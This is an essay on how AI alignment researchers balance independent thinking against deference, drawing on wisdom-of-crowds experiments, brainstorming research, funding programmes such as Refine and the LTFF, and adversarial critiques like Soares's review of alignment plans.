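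Advocates also recommend reporting one's own impression separately from one's all-things-considered belief, a distinction Nanda tries to keep. Suppose Ines's own arguments give a 60% chance that some technique will work, but most people she respects say 20%, so she settles on 30%. If she tells a colleague only "30%", he may treat it as a new opinion when it mostly reflects ones he has already heard. If she gives both numbers, he learns what her own arguments suggest and how likely she thinks success is overall. At least one forecaster in the 2026 debate over AI timelines usually quotes probabilities closer to his own impression, to avoid starting a cascade.

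### Why researchers want an inside view

Nanda lists four reasons to form an inside view. It may be more accurate than a borrowed opinion, it helps with motivation, it improves research, and it is good for the community's thinking. He cares most about motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. Research quality comes next, since researchers make many small decisions every day and need to know what their work is for. He gives much less weight to the benefit to the community's thinking, which is the reason closest to engineered independence.

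He says the advice made him think he had to work out by himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which agenda was best. The anxiety almost made him give up on the field. He now tells people that they can start work without an inside view, or never form one, and that in the long run they should spend perhaps 10% of their time thinking about such questions. He still defers a lot on big decisions.

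*rant on LW culture about how to do research* describes a similar experience with LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. Posts there seemed to suggest that researchers should work out from nothing how to align a superintelligence. The author couldn't do this, and ended up doing nothing or only loosely related work. Joining an alignment programme changed their mind, because the researchers there relied heavily on earlier work and improved on it.

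The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks Nanda undersold how much forming your own view helps your research. In his example, an expert, Alice, tells Bob that the most valuable topic is robustness, meaning that neural networks keep working in unusual conditions. That one word leaves out most of her reasons, and if Bob starts a project without understanding them, he will probably improve the wrong kind of robustness. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress. Bob's own thinking might lead him to impact regularisation, which discourages an AI system from causing large side effects, and where he might have a 50% chance. Alice is more likely to be right about which topic matters, but robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up for the difference in Bob's chances. Shah can't readily think of anyone who has done great independent safety research without an inside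 view, though he accepts that Bob might do better still by working on Alice's agenda with her as his mentor. Nanda largely agreed about people who want to lead research, but thinks they can form their views on the job.

This is a good argument for understanding one's work, but it doesn't require Bob to disagree with Alice. He could rebuild her whole model of the problem in his own head, which would give him an inside view with all her mistakes. Nanda's method encourages some of this copying. He asks researchers to explain their views, then paraphrases what they say until they accept his summary. When he described the method, he was working under Chris Olah at Anthropic, and one of his top priorities was to absorb as many of Olah's conceptual frameworks as he could.

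The 2026 debate over AI timelines raises the same problem for forecasts. *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* recounts its author's half-joking idea of rolling a die to choose a forecaster and planning a career around that person's date. Well-known forecasters had spent thousands more hours on the question, so the author was unlikely to do better. It still recommends deferring on timelines, but only after studying the arguments. People who defer blindly can't update when new evidence arrives, and their forecasts add nothing to surveys and prediction markets, which depend on participants' independence. Choosing whom to trust also takes judgement, since lab leaders, professors and forecasting platforms give different answers.

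Because the experts disagree, some others in the debate recommend planning for a wide range of dates. The forecaster who quotes his own impression gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and thinks deferring to other experts makes little difference to his view.

### Shared errors survive separate thinking

A simple formula shows how much independence matters when a group averages its judgements. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has a variance of s², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. When the estimates are added, the variance of the total consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

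s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r).

This is the same as rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. The first term comes from errors that people share, and adding people doesn't reduce it. The second comes from errors they make separately, and it shrinks as the group grows. With r at 0.3, the average of a hundred judgements still has about 31% of a single judge's variance, compared with 1% if the judgements were fully independent.

The table shows how many fully independent judges would do as well as each group.

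| Correlation between errors | Group of 10 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, ten people are worth 2.7 independent judges, and adding ninety more people raises this only to 3.3. Lowering the correlation among the original ten to 0.1 would raise it from 2.7 to 5.3.

Forming a view before hearing the consensus removes the correlation that comes from copying, but not the correlation that comes from having learned the same things. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) separates these two causes and notes that a public record of two people's judgements may not show which one made them agree. To tell the causes apart, a group has to record what each person thought first and when they saw the others' answers. Even then, first answers may agree closely only because everyone is right, so measuring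 shared error requires questions whose answers eventually become known. Many alignment questions don't have such answers yet.

Alignment researchers' errors probably overlap, because many of them read the same forums and learn from the same mentors long before they try to work out their own views. Advice on independent thinking can add to the overlap. For example, tsvibt suggests reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical work on alignment and not very much more. People who followed this advice would all start from Yudkowsky's description of the problem, even if they never spoke to each other.

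Where a mistake enters also matters. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) distinguishes between errors each recipient makes in understanding a message and errors introduced before anyone receives it. Ten people's separate misreadings of a paper partly cancel out, but an error in a summary they all read does not.

AI assistants may now spread shared errors in this way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same authoritative source. Someone who spends the hour alone with a chatbot hasn't heard the consensus from colleagues, but may get much the same ideas as everyone else who asks it.

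Deferring less can also make the average worse. Suppose the judgements of a hundred people who consult experts have a correlation of 0.5. Their average then has 50.5% of a single judge's variance. If thinking alone lowers the correlation to 0.3, this falls to 30.7%, but the average improves by that much only if each person is as accurate as before. If their individual variance rises by more than about 64%, the average is less accurate than it was when they consulted experts. *Recursive Organization Improvement* describes the same trade-off, in which committing to a private judgement can preserve a signal and early advice can supply missing knowledge. Recording a first answer and then taking advice keeps both benefits, which is probably the best reason to report both the first answer and the revised one.

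In theory, a group could also remove shared error by weighting its members' estimates. If Jonas's error is always exactly twice Ines's, doubling her estimate and subtracting his gives the right answer. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) finds that a crowd can do well even when its members' opinions are strongly dependent, but the best arrangement may give some people negative influence. To use this method, a research community would have to know how its members' errors are related.

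### Experiments on judging alone first

Two well-known experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether people should see each other's judgements. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

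When students could see other people's answers, they became more confident and their estimates moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so someone consulting the group would have been more likely to overlook it.

Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that makes these results look better. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. The average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' average squared error is 700 and the variance is 600. If they see each other's guesses and move to 100, 110 and 120, the group's squared error is still 100, but the members' average squared error falls to about 167. So when estimates converge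 and the group's error stays the same, the individual estimates must have improved on average. Some of the students' extra confidence in their answers may therefore have been justified. This matters in research because people there act on their own beliefs more often than on the group's average.

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment in which networks of 40 people did tasks such as estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone first answered alone. In the decentralised networks, each person then saw the average answer of four neighbours and could revise their own, in each of two rounds. The error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with a drop in 12 of the 13 networks. Individual error fell further, from 0.99 to 0.76. When people revised without seeing anyone else's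 answers, the group's error barely changed.

The improvement came from some people revising their guesses more than others. If Ines guesses 110 and Jonas guesses 150 when the answer is 100, their average is 130. If both move halfway towards the other, the average stays at 130. But if Ines moves a quarter of the way and Jonas three-quarters, both end up at 120. In the experiment, people with larger errors tended to revise more than others who were equally far from their neighbours' average (a correlation of 0.25). An inside view might help in the same way by giving people with good arguments a reason to move less towards the consensus, but it might equally make people with bad arguments move less.

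Becker and colleagues also tested networks in which everyone saw only one central person's answers. When that person's first answer lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Otherwise, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. People who did well on one question were hardly more likely than others to do well on the next, so nobody could have chosen a reliable central person from past results.

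The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In both, estimates converged and the group's error fell slightly, though Lorenz and colleagues found only partial statistical support for the fall. They attribute it partly to the kind of average they showed people. When participants estimated Switzerland's population density, the true answer was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary average of the first answers to 2,644. The geometric mean, which gives such guesses less weight, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues judged groups by the geometric mean but showed people the ordinary average, which pulled their low guesses up towards the truth. Centralisation doesn't explain the difference between the experiments, because everyone in the Zurich groups had equal influence on the average.

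Later work puts more emphasis on people's initial estimates. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, these estimates and the structure of the network together determine whether influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) concludes from a model that it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in general, because the answer depends on how varied and accurate the crowd is to begin with. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that if most people start with the same bias, exchanging estimates moves them closer together around the wrong answer, which looks like agreement.

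Everyone in both experiments formed a view first, so the experiments show what happens when people compare answers afterwards but don't test whether people should form a view first. A proper test would show some participants the consensus before they made their first estimate.

Other studies suggest that people should compare reasons as well as answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment in which one minute of small-group discussion improved on independent judgements. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI models showed a similar pattern when estimating the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar. Seeing other models' numbers improved their estimates a little, and discussion improved them much more. They did best when they gave a final estimate individually after the discussion. A researcher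 who thinks alone for an hour and then argues with others is doing something similar.

### Coming up with ideas alone

Unlike someone estimating a quantity with a right answer, a newcomer writing naive hypotheses is trying to produce new ideas. Psychologists have long known that people do this better alone. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four people who had worked alone. After removing duplicates, they found that the people working alone had produced nearly twice as many ideas.

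People brainstorming in a group produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, but this is weaker evidence for independent thinking than it looks. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe put people in separate rooms but let only one of them speak at a time. Their output fell to about the level of a real group, even when they couldn't hear each other. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from waiting for a turn, which people who exchange ideas in writing don't have to do.

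Research on fixation is more directly relevant to reading the literature first. David Jansson and Steven Smith gave designers a problem, such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed half of them an example with obvious faults. That half copied more of the example's features, including ones the instructions had ruled out. In later experiments by Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher, people inventing imaginary creatures borrowed features from examples they had seen, even when asked to make theirs as different as possible. This supports writing before reading, since trying to ignore what one has read doesn't seem to work well.

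But people who have seen no examples also produce similar ideas. When Ward asked students to draw animals from another planet, most drew symmetrical creatures with eyes and legs. They had not copied each other, but they all knew the same animals. A newcomer's naive hypotheses about AI may come from the same films, textbooks and forum posts as everyone else's. They may also repeat old mistakes. And proposing an alignment technique takes much more specialist knowledge than sketching a cup.

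### Which model represents the practice

Forming a view before reading the consensus changes what researchers believe before they communicate, and the order in which they think and listen. It doesn't remove any links between them, so Zollman's comparison of sparse and dense networks doesn't represent it. Models in which people start with separate estimates and then move towards their neighbours' average come closer, as does the marble game if everyone writes down an answer before the announcements begin.

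Zollman's simulations already include much of the independence that the practice is supposed to create. Each researcher's starting credence is a separate random draw, so even a small community usually includes some optimists about the new method. If all the researchers had learned the same view from the same sources, they would in effect share one draw. Half the time that draw would fall below 0.5, and nobody would try the new method, however few links the researchers had. Working out an argument alone may also make people more attached to it, in which case the practice would protect diversity partly by making people stubborn.

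Whom people talk to after forming their views also matters. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, simulated 100 agents who each started with one piece of evidence, reasoned perfectly and shared honestly. When agents met others of all opinions, sharing more evidence per meeting brought nearly all of them to the truth. When they mostly met agents who already agreed with them, those who had started with misleading evidence collected more of it, and the group split. Sharing evidence still helped a little on average, but much less than it could have. Researchers who form a view alone and then join a team that shares it may likewise collect mostly evidence that supports it.

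## Whether funding lone researchers produces new agendas

A researcher who has formed a view alone can keep working alone instead of joining a team that already shares it. Some funders pay people outside the main alignment organisations to follow their own ideas, hoping that a few will start research agendas that nobody inside would have thought of. There is little evidence that this works. An incubator that set out in 2022 to produce radically different agendas produced none by its founder's count, though it had only five participants and lasted three months.

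### The argument for backing outsiders

For many years, MIRI was the obvious place to work on alignment or to donate. One critic complained in 2022 that the newer organisations, though different from MIRI, resembled each other because they all worked on the kinds of ideas that interested Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. If most approaches come from a few people, they may share those people's mistakes.

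*How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), from the alignment company Conjecture, explains why newcomers to conceptual research find it hard to explore very different approaches. Conceptual research is the attempt to work out what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like. Most newcomers learn it from a few established researchers and absorb their assumptions along with their advice. Adam Shimi, who worked at Conjecture, thought that none of the existing approaches would be enough. He argued that important discoveries on hard problems often come from many partial attempts, so a new agenda could be useful even if it was mistaken.

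As with Dung and Mai's safeguards, funding lone researchers works only if they fail for different reasons. If twenty people each had an independent 5% chance of starting an agenda that matters, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%, but twenty people with the same idea might do no better than one person.

Many newcomers seem to start with the same idea. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who has trained many of them, guesses that about three-quarters of those from machine learning start by suggesting some way to train one AI to help align another. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) quotes Shimi's remark that people looking for a direction nobody has tried usually choose the most obvious one, which everyone has tried.

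Wentworth still thinks the field suits independent researchers, because it lacks the right questions as well as the answers, and people who work for an organisation often have to accept its questions. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, he said that most substantive alignment research was then best done independently. He expected this advantage to shrink once researchers agreed on what to ask.

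### Whether agreement is a good sign

Other people welcome capable researchers ending up on similar agendas. Wentworth told AXRP that he, Christiano and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had started from very different directions and come to work on basically the same problem, how people divide the world into concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2022) treats this kind of convergence as a typical sign that a field is about to settle on shared questions and methods. If researchers have separately judged one problem the most promising, moving some of them to another for variety could waste their effort.

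Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independently they worked. If three people each picked one of ten problems at random, all three would match only once in 100 tries, so a match would suggest that they had noticed something real. But they might have read the same things. Wentworth admitted that he had known Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays since college, had followed MIRI's work for years and had attended its summer programme in 2019. He pointed out that many people with as much exposure to MIRI, including some of its employees, hold different views. So exposure alone doesn't produce agreement, though it may still have contributed. He also noticed the match after the fact, in a field where some researchers would be working on the same problem by chance.

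In late 2022, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Only about a third of McLean's experts named interpretability as a top research direction, so the field probably didn't converge that far. Even people who study how concepts form have several theories. *Research Reflections* describes one researcher's hope of bringing together four of them, including Wentworth's and his own.

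Leventov's *For alignment, we should simultaneously use multiple theories* (2023) raises a different objection to funding new agendas and names Shimi's position as its target. Leventov thinks human values are too complex for any single theory, so it is a mistake to look for the one that will solve alignment. He would concentrate on at most five to seven existing theories and apply them together. In his made-up example, one theory captures 90% of the complexity of human values, a second raises the total to 95% and a third to 97%. He prefers theories that are scientifically sound, that engineers can build into software, and that a lab or an influential researcher already supports.

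His argument depends mainly on his belief that existing theories are very unlikely to share a blind spot. Yet in his own example they overlap a lot, because the second theory fills only half the gap left by the first. If three theories each captured 90% and their gaps were unrelated, together they would capture 99.9%. The more the existing theories overlap, the less another of the same kind adds and the more a new kind might. But the researchers he mentions, such as Yann LeCun and Karl Friston, come from outside the circle around MIRI and Christiano, so his shortlist could be more varied than the complaint about common ancestry suggests. An organiser of MATS, a large training programme, told him there was some chance that alignment would need radically new approaches, in which case the best five to seven existing theories would not be enough.

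### How Refine worked

Shimi hoped Refine would produce more people like Wentworth and Christiano, who have agendas of their own. Conjecture hosted the programme from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for it, and had earlier paid for Shimi's own year of independent research. Participants received travel, housing and a stipend that Shimi had advertised as about $3,000 a month.

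He looked first for persistence and resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and last for an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

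Under Conjecture's plan, participants would first read posts by five prominent alignment researchers with different views. They would then spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone can make progress on a problem like alignment. For the other ten weeks, participants would propose ideas and discuss each idea's assumptions, useful parts and limits with Shimi. They would then pursue the questions raised in the discussion, or write up the idea and start again if it led nowhere.

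Shimi mentored everyone himself because he wanted the mentor to be a generalist who could see value and problems in almost any approach. He hoped this would stop participants from inheriting a specialist's assumptions. Five established researchers agreed to judge at least some of the work. Two of them, Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, had also written posts on the reading list, so the programme stayed fairly close to the existing field.

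### Zero out of five

Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports on the five participants a few weeks after the programme ended. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, though these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the last felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its goal of producing radically different agendas, and he planned no further cohorts.

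He blamed the applicant pool first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers, so he could not expect to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to start at once, could cope with the strain of independent work, had their own ideas and changed their minds when they were wrong. Most participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one.

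The programme consisted mostly of discussing two of Shimi's own topics and giving feedback on ideas. In hindsight, he would have tried to increase originality by adding exercises, an early effort to find holes in participants' models of alignment, and a broad tour of current research.

Shimi still reported many benefits. The participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and several established researchers told him that participants had come to understand the problem deeply. Some had already worked in alignment, so not all of this was due to Refine. Shimi also received negative feedback. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

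A researcher who later discussed Refine with Shimi thought Shimi had been too harsh. The researcher argued that even a perfectly run programme would rarely produce a new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, the two participants with their own research ideas look like successes. The researcher also thought three months was clearly too short. Someone else in the discussion suggested asking established researchers whether participants were on their way to promising new directions.

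If such a programme gave each of five participants a 20% chance of starting a radically new agenda, it would still produce none 33% of the time. Even with a 45% chance each, it would produce none one time in 20. Seeing no new agendas from five participants therefore makes a very high success rate unlikely, but it is consistent with both a programme that never works and one that works for one person in ten.

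Refine is even weaker evidence about isolation. The participants met many alignment researchers and other newcomers, discussed their ideas with the same mentor, and supported each other. Nobody compared them with similar people who had worked alone. Refine tested whether Shimi could recruit unusual people and mentor them without steering them towards an existing agenda, and his explanations for the result mostly concern recruitment and mentoring.

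He later doubted the goal too. He decided that creating new researchers leaves them to work out what would solve alignment, and he preferred to work on that himself.

### Mentors, other disciplines and peers

MATS takes nearly the opposite approach to Refine. It usually pairs each newcomer with an established researcher, and Conjecture compared it to an accelerated PhD that trains people for existing agendas. A participant in the first round, in 2021–22, said it was more open-ended. MATS organisers said in 2023 that they did not aim to maximise originality, although they had run workshops on research strategy.

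Mentoring can protect independence if it teaches people to criticise their own ideas. In his part of MATS, Wentworth had participants practise predicting his and Yudkowsky's objections. One critic worried that this would make them think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth replied that participants sometimes answered an objection by saying they had predicted he would raise it, which implied that they still disagreed. He estimated that the programme got participants past the same first few bad ideas about three years sooner, but this was his own impression of people he had trained.

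PIBBSS recruits people from other disciplines, which addresses the problem Shimi put first. It aims for diversity and doesn't necessarily expect its fellows to start new agendas. Shimi thought that it had brought together a more varied group than Refine, but that it had also struggled to recruit from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

The AFFINE seminar, first held in 2026, tried to free people from deadlines. Thirty participants, most with some scientific or technical background, spent a month on theoretical questions without having to produce anything. At first they didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers say they solved this by plainly telling participants not to work on anything they could make real progress on within a month.

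AFFINE had mentors, including Linsefors from Refine, but participants learned mostly from each other. An app showed who could explain which topic, and the organisers concluded that the next seminar should have fewer scheduled activities and more time for talking at whiteboards. AFFINE therefore removed the pressure to publish by surrounding people with colleagues rather than by leaving them alone.

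Surveyed participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 other people from the seminar. High ratings don't show that a programme produces new agendas, since Refine's participants were also enthusiastic.

### Who pays people to work alone

The LTFF was for years the best-known funder of independent alignment researchers. Its managers argued in 2024 that it should support early-stage researchers outside the major labs, people moving into the field, and unusual projects that other funders might find too risky. They also wanted to balance the influence of AI companies, which pay for much of the technical safety work. A researcher who hopes for a job at one of these companies may hesitate to criticise it.

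In 2026 the fund announced that it would close. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders have appeared since it started in 2017 and that its managers want to do other work. He also mentions that grants to individuals were among those that could be legally complex for the charity that housed the fund. Some of the grants he was most excited about took disproportionate time, and he found himself limiting what he would consider. A funder that exists to back unusual people can thus become more cautious for reasons unrelated to their research.

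*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces the LTFF's successor. Individuals can apply, but the new fund stresses that the field lacks organisations more than it lacks ways of training people. Parikh's team will also give away part of the remaining LTFF money through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. If most funders trust the same few evaluators, an applicant whose idea those evaluators dislike will lose nearly all the funders at once.

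The UK AI Security Institute's fund is much larger, with over £27 million in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. However, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* restricts eligibility to researchers based at universities, non-profits or companies. Successful applicants normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. These conditions suit a university department better than someone without an employer or savings.

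| Funder | Money | Size of grants | Who or what it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | Just under $35 million since 2017 | About $43,000 on average, over 820 grants | Individuals and organisations |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start | Typically below $150,000 | Individuals and organisations, mostly with early-stage projects |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in the first round | Varies | Individuals, companies and non-profits |
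| The Alignment Project | Over £27 million in the first round | £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers based at an organisation |

The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000, more than ten times the LTFF's. When the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards in February 2026, officials expected a second round, but UK AISI has since said that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reserves what is left of a fund backed by AI companies for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, which leaves little room for someone who wants to question how the field defines its problems.

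Smaller donors are more flexible. Manifund, a platform where selected people give away donors' money, lists recent grants as small as $5,000 for an alignment seminar and $25,000 for PIBBSS. Many of its larger grants in 2025 and 2026 also went to organisations or programmes.

These figures measure what funders spent, but not how many new agendas resulted. In 2022, Shimi knew of no outcome statistics for MATS or similar programmes. The LTFF's managers believed that many people now working productively in the field owed part of their start to the fund, and invited readers to search online for the fund's name alongside the names of researchers they respected. That method misses the grants that didn't work. The new fund has promised quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026, and expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing.

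### What working alone costs

Lone researchers have trouble getting feedback. According to Conjecture, the Alignment Forum gave little even to established researchers in 2022, and newcomers often knew nobody they could ask. Wentworth writes in his guide that experienced researchers skip most posts that don't look promising, partly because explaining what is wrong with them takes so much work. He advises newcomers to write to people directly. He had no employer, but he told AXRP that online forums and shared offices in Berkeley were hugely valuable to him, so even a leading independent researcher depended on regular contact with others.

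Without feedback, people can spend months on an idea that someone else has already tried. Reading helps only if the earlier attempt is public. The 2022 critic complained that MIRI's secrecy kept others from learning from its failed approaches, so a lone researcher could repeat one without knowing. Wentworth guesses that most newcomers need about five years to go from a first idea to plausibly useful work, and that they get there faster when they look for flaws in their own plans or let others look.

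Few grants last that long. At $100,000 a year, a rate the LTFF's managers used in their estimates, the fund's average grant would pay for about five months. Someone who needed five years would have to win nearly twelve such grants in a row. Funding can also run short quickly. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reports that in 2023 grantmakers went from a surplus to a shortage within a month or two.

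Longer grants with fewer conditions would help. *Alignment Fellowship* proposes paying about three people, possibly $200,000 each, to work for two years on whatever they like, because constantly having to justify one's work is distracting and can distort it. One commenter thought that even $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years would relieve many people of a lot of worry. The $600,000 needed for three large grants would fund eight of these smaller ones at the higher rate. The same commenter had once spent $12,000 on training for a mathematician who later discovered strange "glitch tokens" in language models, a popular finding on the Alignment Forum, but one success chosen afterwards is weak evidence of how often such grants work.

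Someone still has to choose the recipients, and the most original work may be the hardest to judge. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* notes that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work stays hard to understand for years. Funders may then rely on people they trust. In 2021, Wentworth said that successful applicants to the LTFF usually needed an exceptionally clear application, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed they understood the problem. In the discussion of the fellowship, one person suggested funding the proposals that a prediction market expected Yudkowsky or Wentworth to like best. Another objected that this would punish anyone who tried to explore what those two had missed.

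## Whether adversarial review of agendas protects disagreement

Organised criticism can partly protect an idea that funders' trusted judges dislike, because critics have to put their objections in writing and supporters can answer them. It could also end a line of work by persuading the people who pursue it. So far, critics in AI alignment have persuaded few people, and some have attacked plans that nobody held.

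### How it differs from peer review

Journal peer reviewers judge whether a finished paper is good enough to publish, and readers rarely see their objections. In adversarial review, a reviewer is explicitly assigned to attack a written version of an agenda, the agenda's supporters publish a reply, and someone records what each side changed. Adversarial collaboration goes further. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

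Few critiques in alignment have had all these features. In 2021 Adam Shimi and two other researchers tried something closer to peer review by publishing long reviews of a few Alignment Forum posts. In 2023 a group called Omega published critiques of two safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, after showing the organisations drafts. Omega's members stayed anonymous, which protected them but kept readers from checking whether they favoured a rival agenda.

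Review conflicts with the other three practices because it makes rival camps read each other, and one influential critic can give many people the same opinion. Suppose ten of a hundred agendas are sound. A critic finds a fatal flaw in 60% of the unsound agendas and wrongly reports one in 10% of the sound ones. If researchers drop every agenda the critic rejects, 45 survive and nine of them are sound, so the share of sound agendas doubles from 10% to 20%. But if the critic has the same blind spot as the rest of the field and wrongly rejects half the sound agendas, only five sound ones survive. Critics with different assumptions would be less likely to reject the same sound agendas, and a published reply might save some of them.

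### Attacking plans from outside

Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the best-known critique of this kind, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, in July 2022. He went through more than a dozen approaches and asked whether each dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training while its alignment does not. By his count, about three approaches supported by MIRI attacked part of this problem, one or two others might help if they succeeded beyond his expectations, and at least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it.

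He had a clear task but mostly had no written text to critique. All but one of the exchanges are imaginary dialogues with named researchers, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He consulted few of these researchers because earlier consultation had delayed the post.

The replies show the problems this caused. Soares has an imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt propose training AI to be truthful. The researcher who wrote most of the alignment appendix to the paper behind this idea replied that such training was not in itself a plan for the central problems. A researcher working on another of the plans said it was not meant to deal with a sharp left turn. John Wentworth corrected Soares's account of how Wentworth spent his time. Even Stuart Armstrong, whom Soares quoted, replied that Soares had mistaken a minor part of his method for the main idea.

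Other replies showed what people actually disagreed about. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he considered did little about a sharp left turn, but explained that he thought one unlikely. Richard Ngo put the chance that Soares's view was right at perhaps 20%. Paul Christiano preferred to look for concrete ways a plan could fail, and said his own team spent much of its time trying to break its proposals. Wentworth objected that making the problem concrete might itself be the hard part. After Christiano explained what he meant by "concrete", Wentworth wrote that he basically accepted the answer. Wentworth clearly changed his mind in the discussion, but about how to do research rather than which agenda is best.

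Soares wants a wider variety of agendas. He doesn't expect Wentworth's to succeed, but if he could say the same of "a hundred pretty-uncorrelated agendas", he would start to think the odds were good. He asks whether an agenda would solve the hard problem if it worked, which lets him support ideas he doubts. But agendas from researchers who don't believe in the sharp left turn will mostly fail this test. If everyone adopted the test, the field would have many solutions to one description of the problem.

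### Arguing face to face

People are harder to misrepresent when they can answer at once. In late 2021, MIRI hosted a series of chatroom debates about how difficult alignment is and how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued mainly with Ngo, Christiano and Shah. Christiano expected today's methods to become steadily more powerful over decades, while Yudkowsky expected a breakthrough that would take people by surprise. MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Together with the discussion that followed, they came to nearly 200,000 words.

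The main disagreements survived the debate. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA discussion*, one participant suggests that more debate would run into the same differences over how far to trust very abstract ideas, and that it might be more productive to get far enough into Yudkowsky's worldview to rederive his conclusions. Another participant tries to break their own proposals but usually doesn't ask Yudkowsky to, because they don't expect his answers to be useful. A critic whom researchers no longer consult won't make their agendas less diverse, but won't help improve them either.

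The debate did produce one clear test. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they differed and that would soon be resolved. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gives an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gives 16%. An observer should multiply the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 16/8, or 2, if it happened, and the odds in Christiano's favour by 92/84, or about 1.1, if it didn't.

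Yudkowsky won when models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard at the IMO in July 2025, and Christiano accepted the result. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had also written in advance that people might reasonably not change their views much, since neither man had thought about the question carefully. After months of argument, the two had found no other clean disagreement that would resolve in time, and this one provided little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

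### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much more organised attempt. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) gave very different estimates of the risk from AI, and neither group persuaded the other. Critics suspected that the two sides hadn't talked enough or that the experts hadn't known the best arguments.

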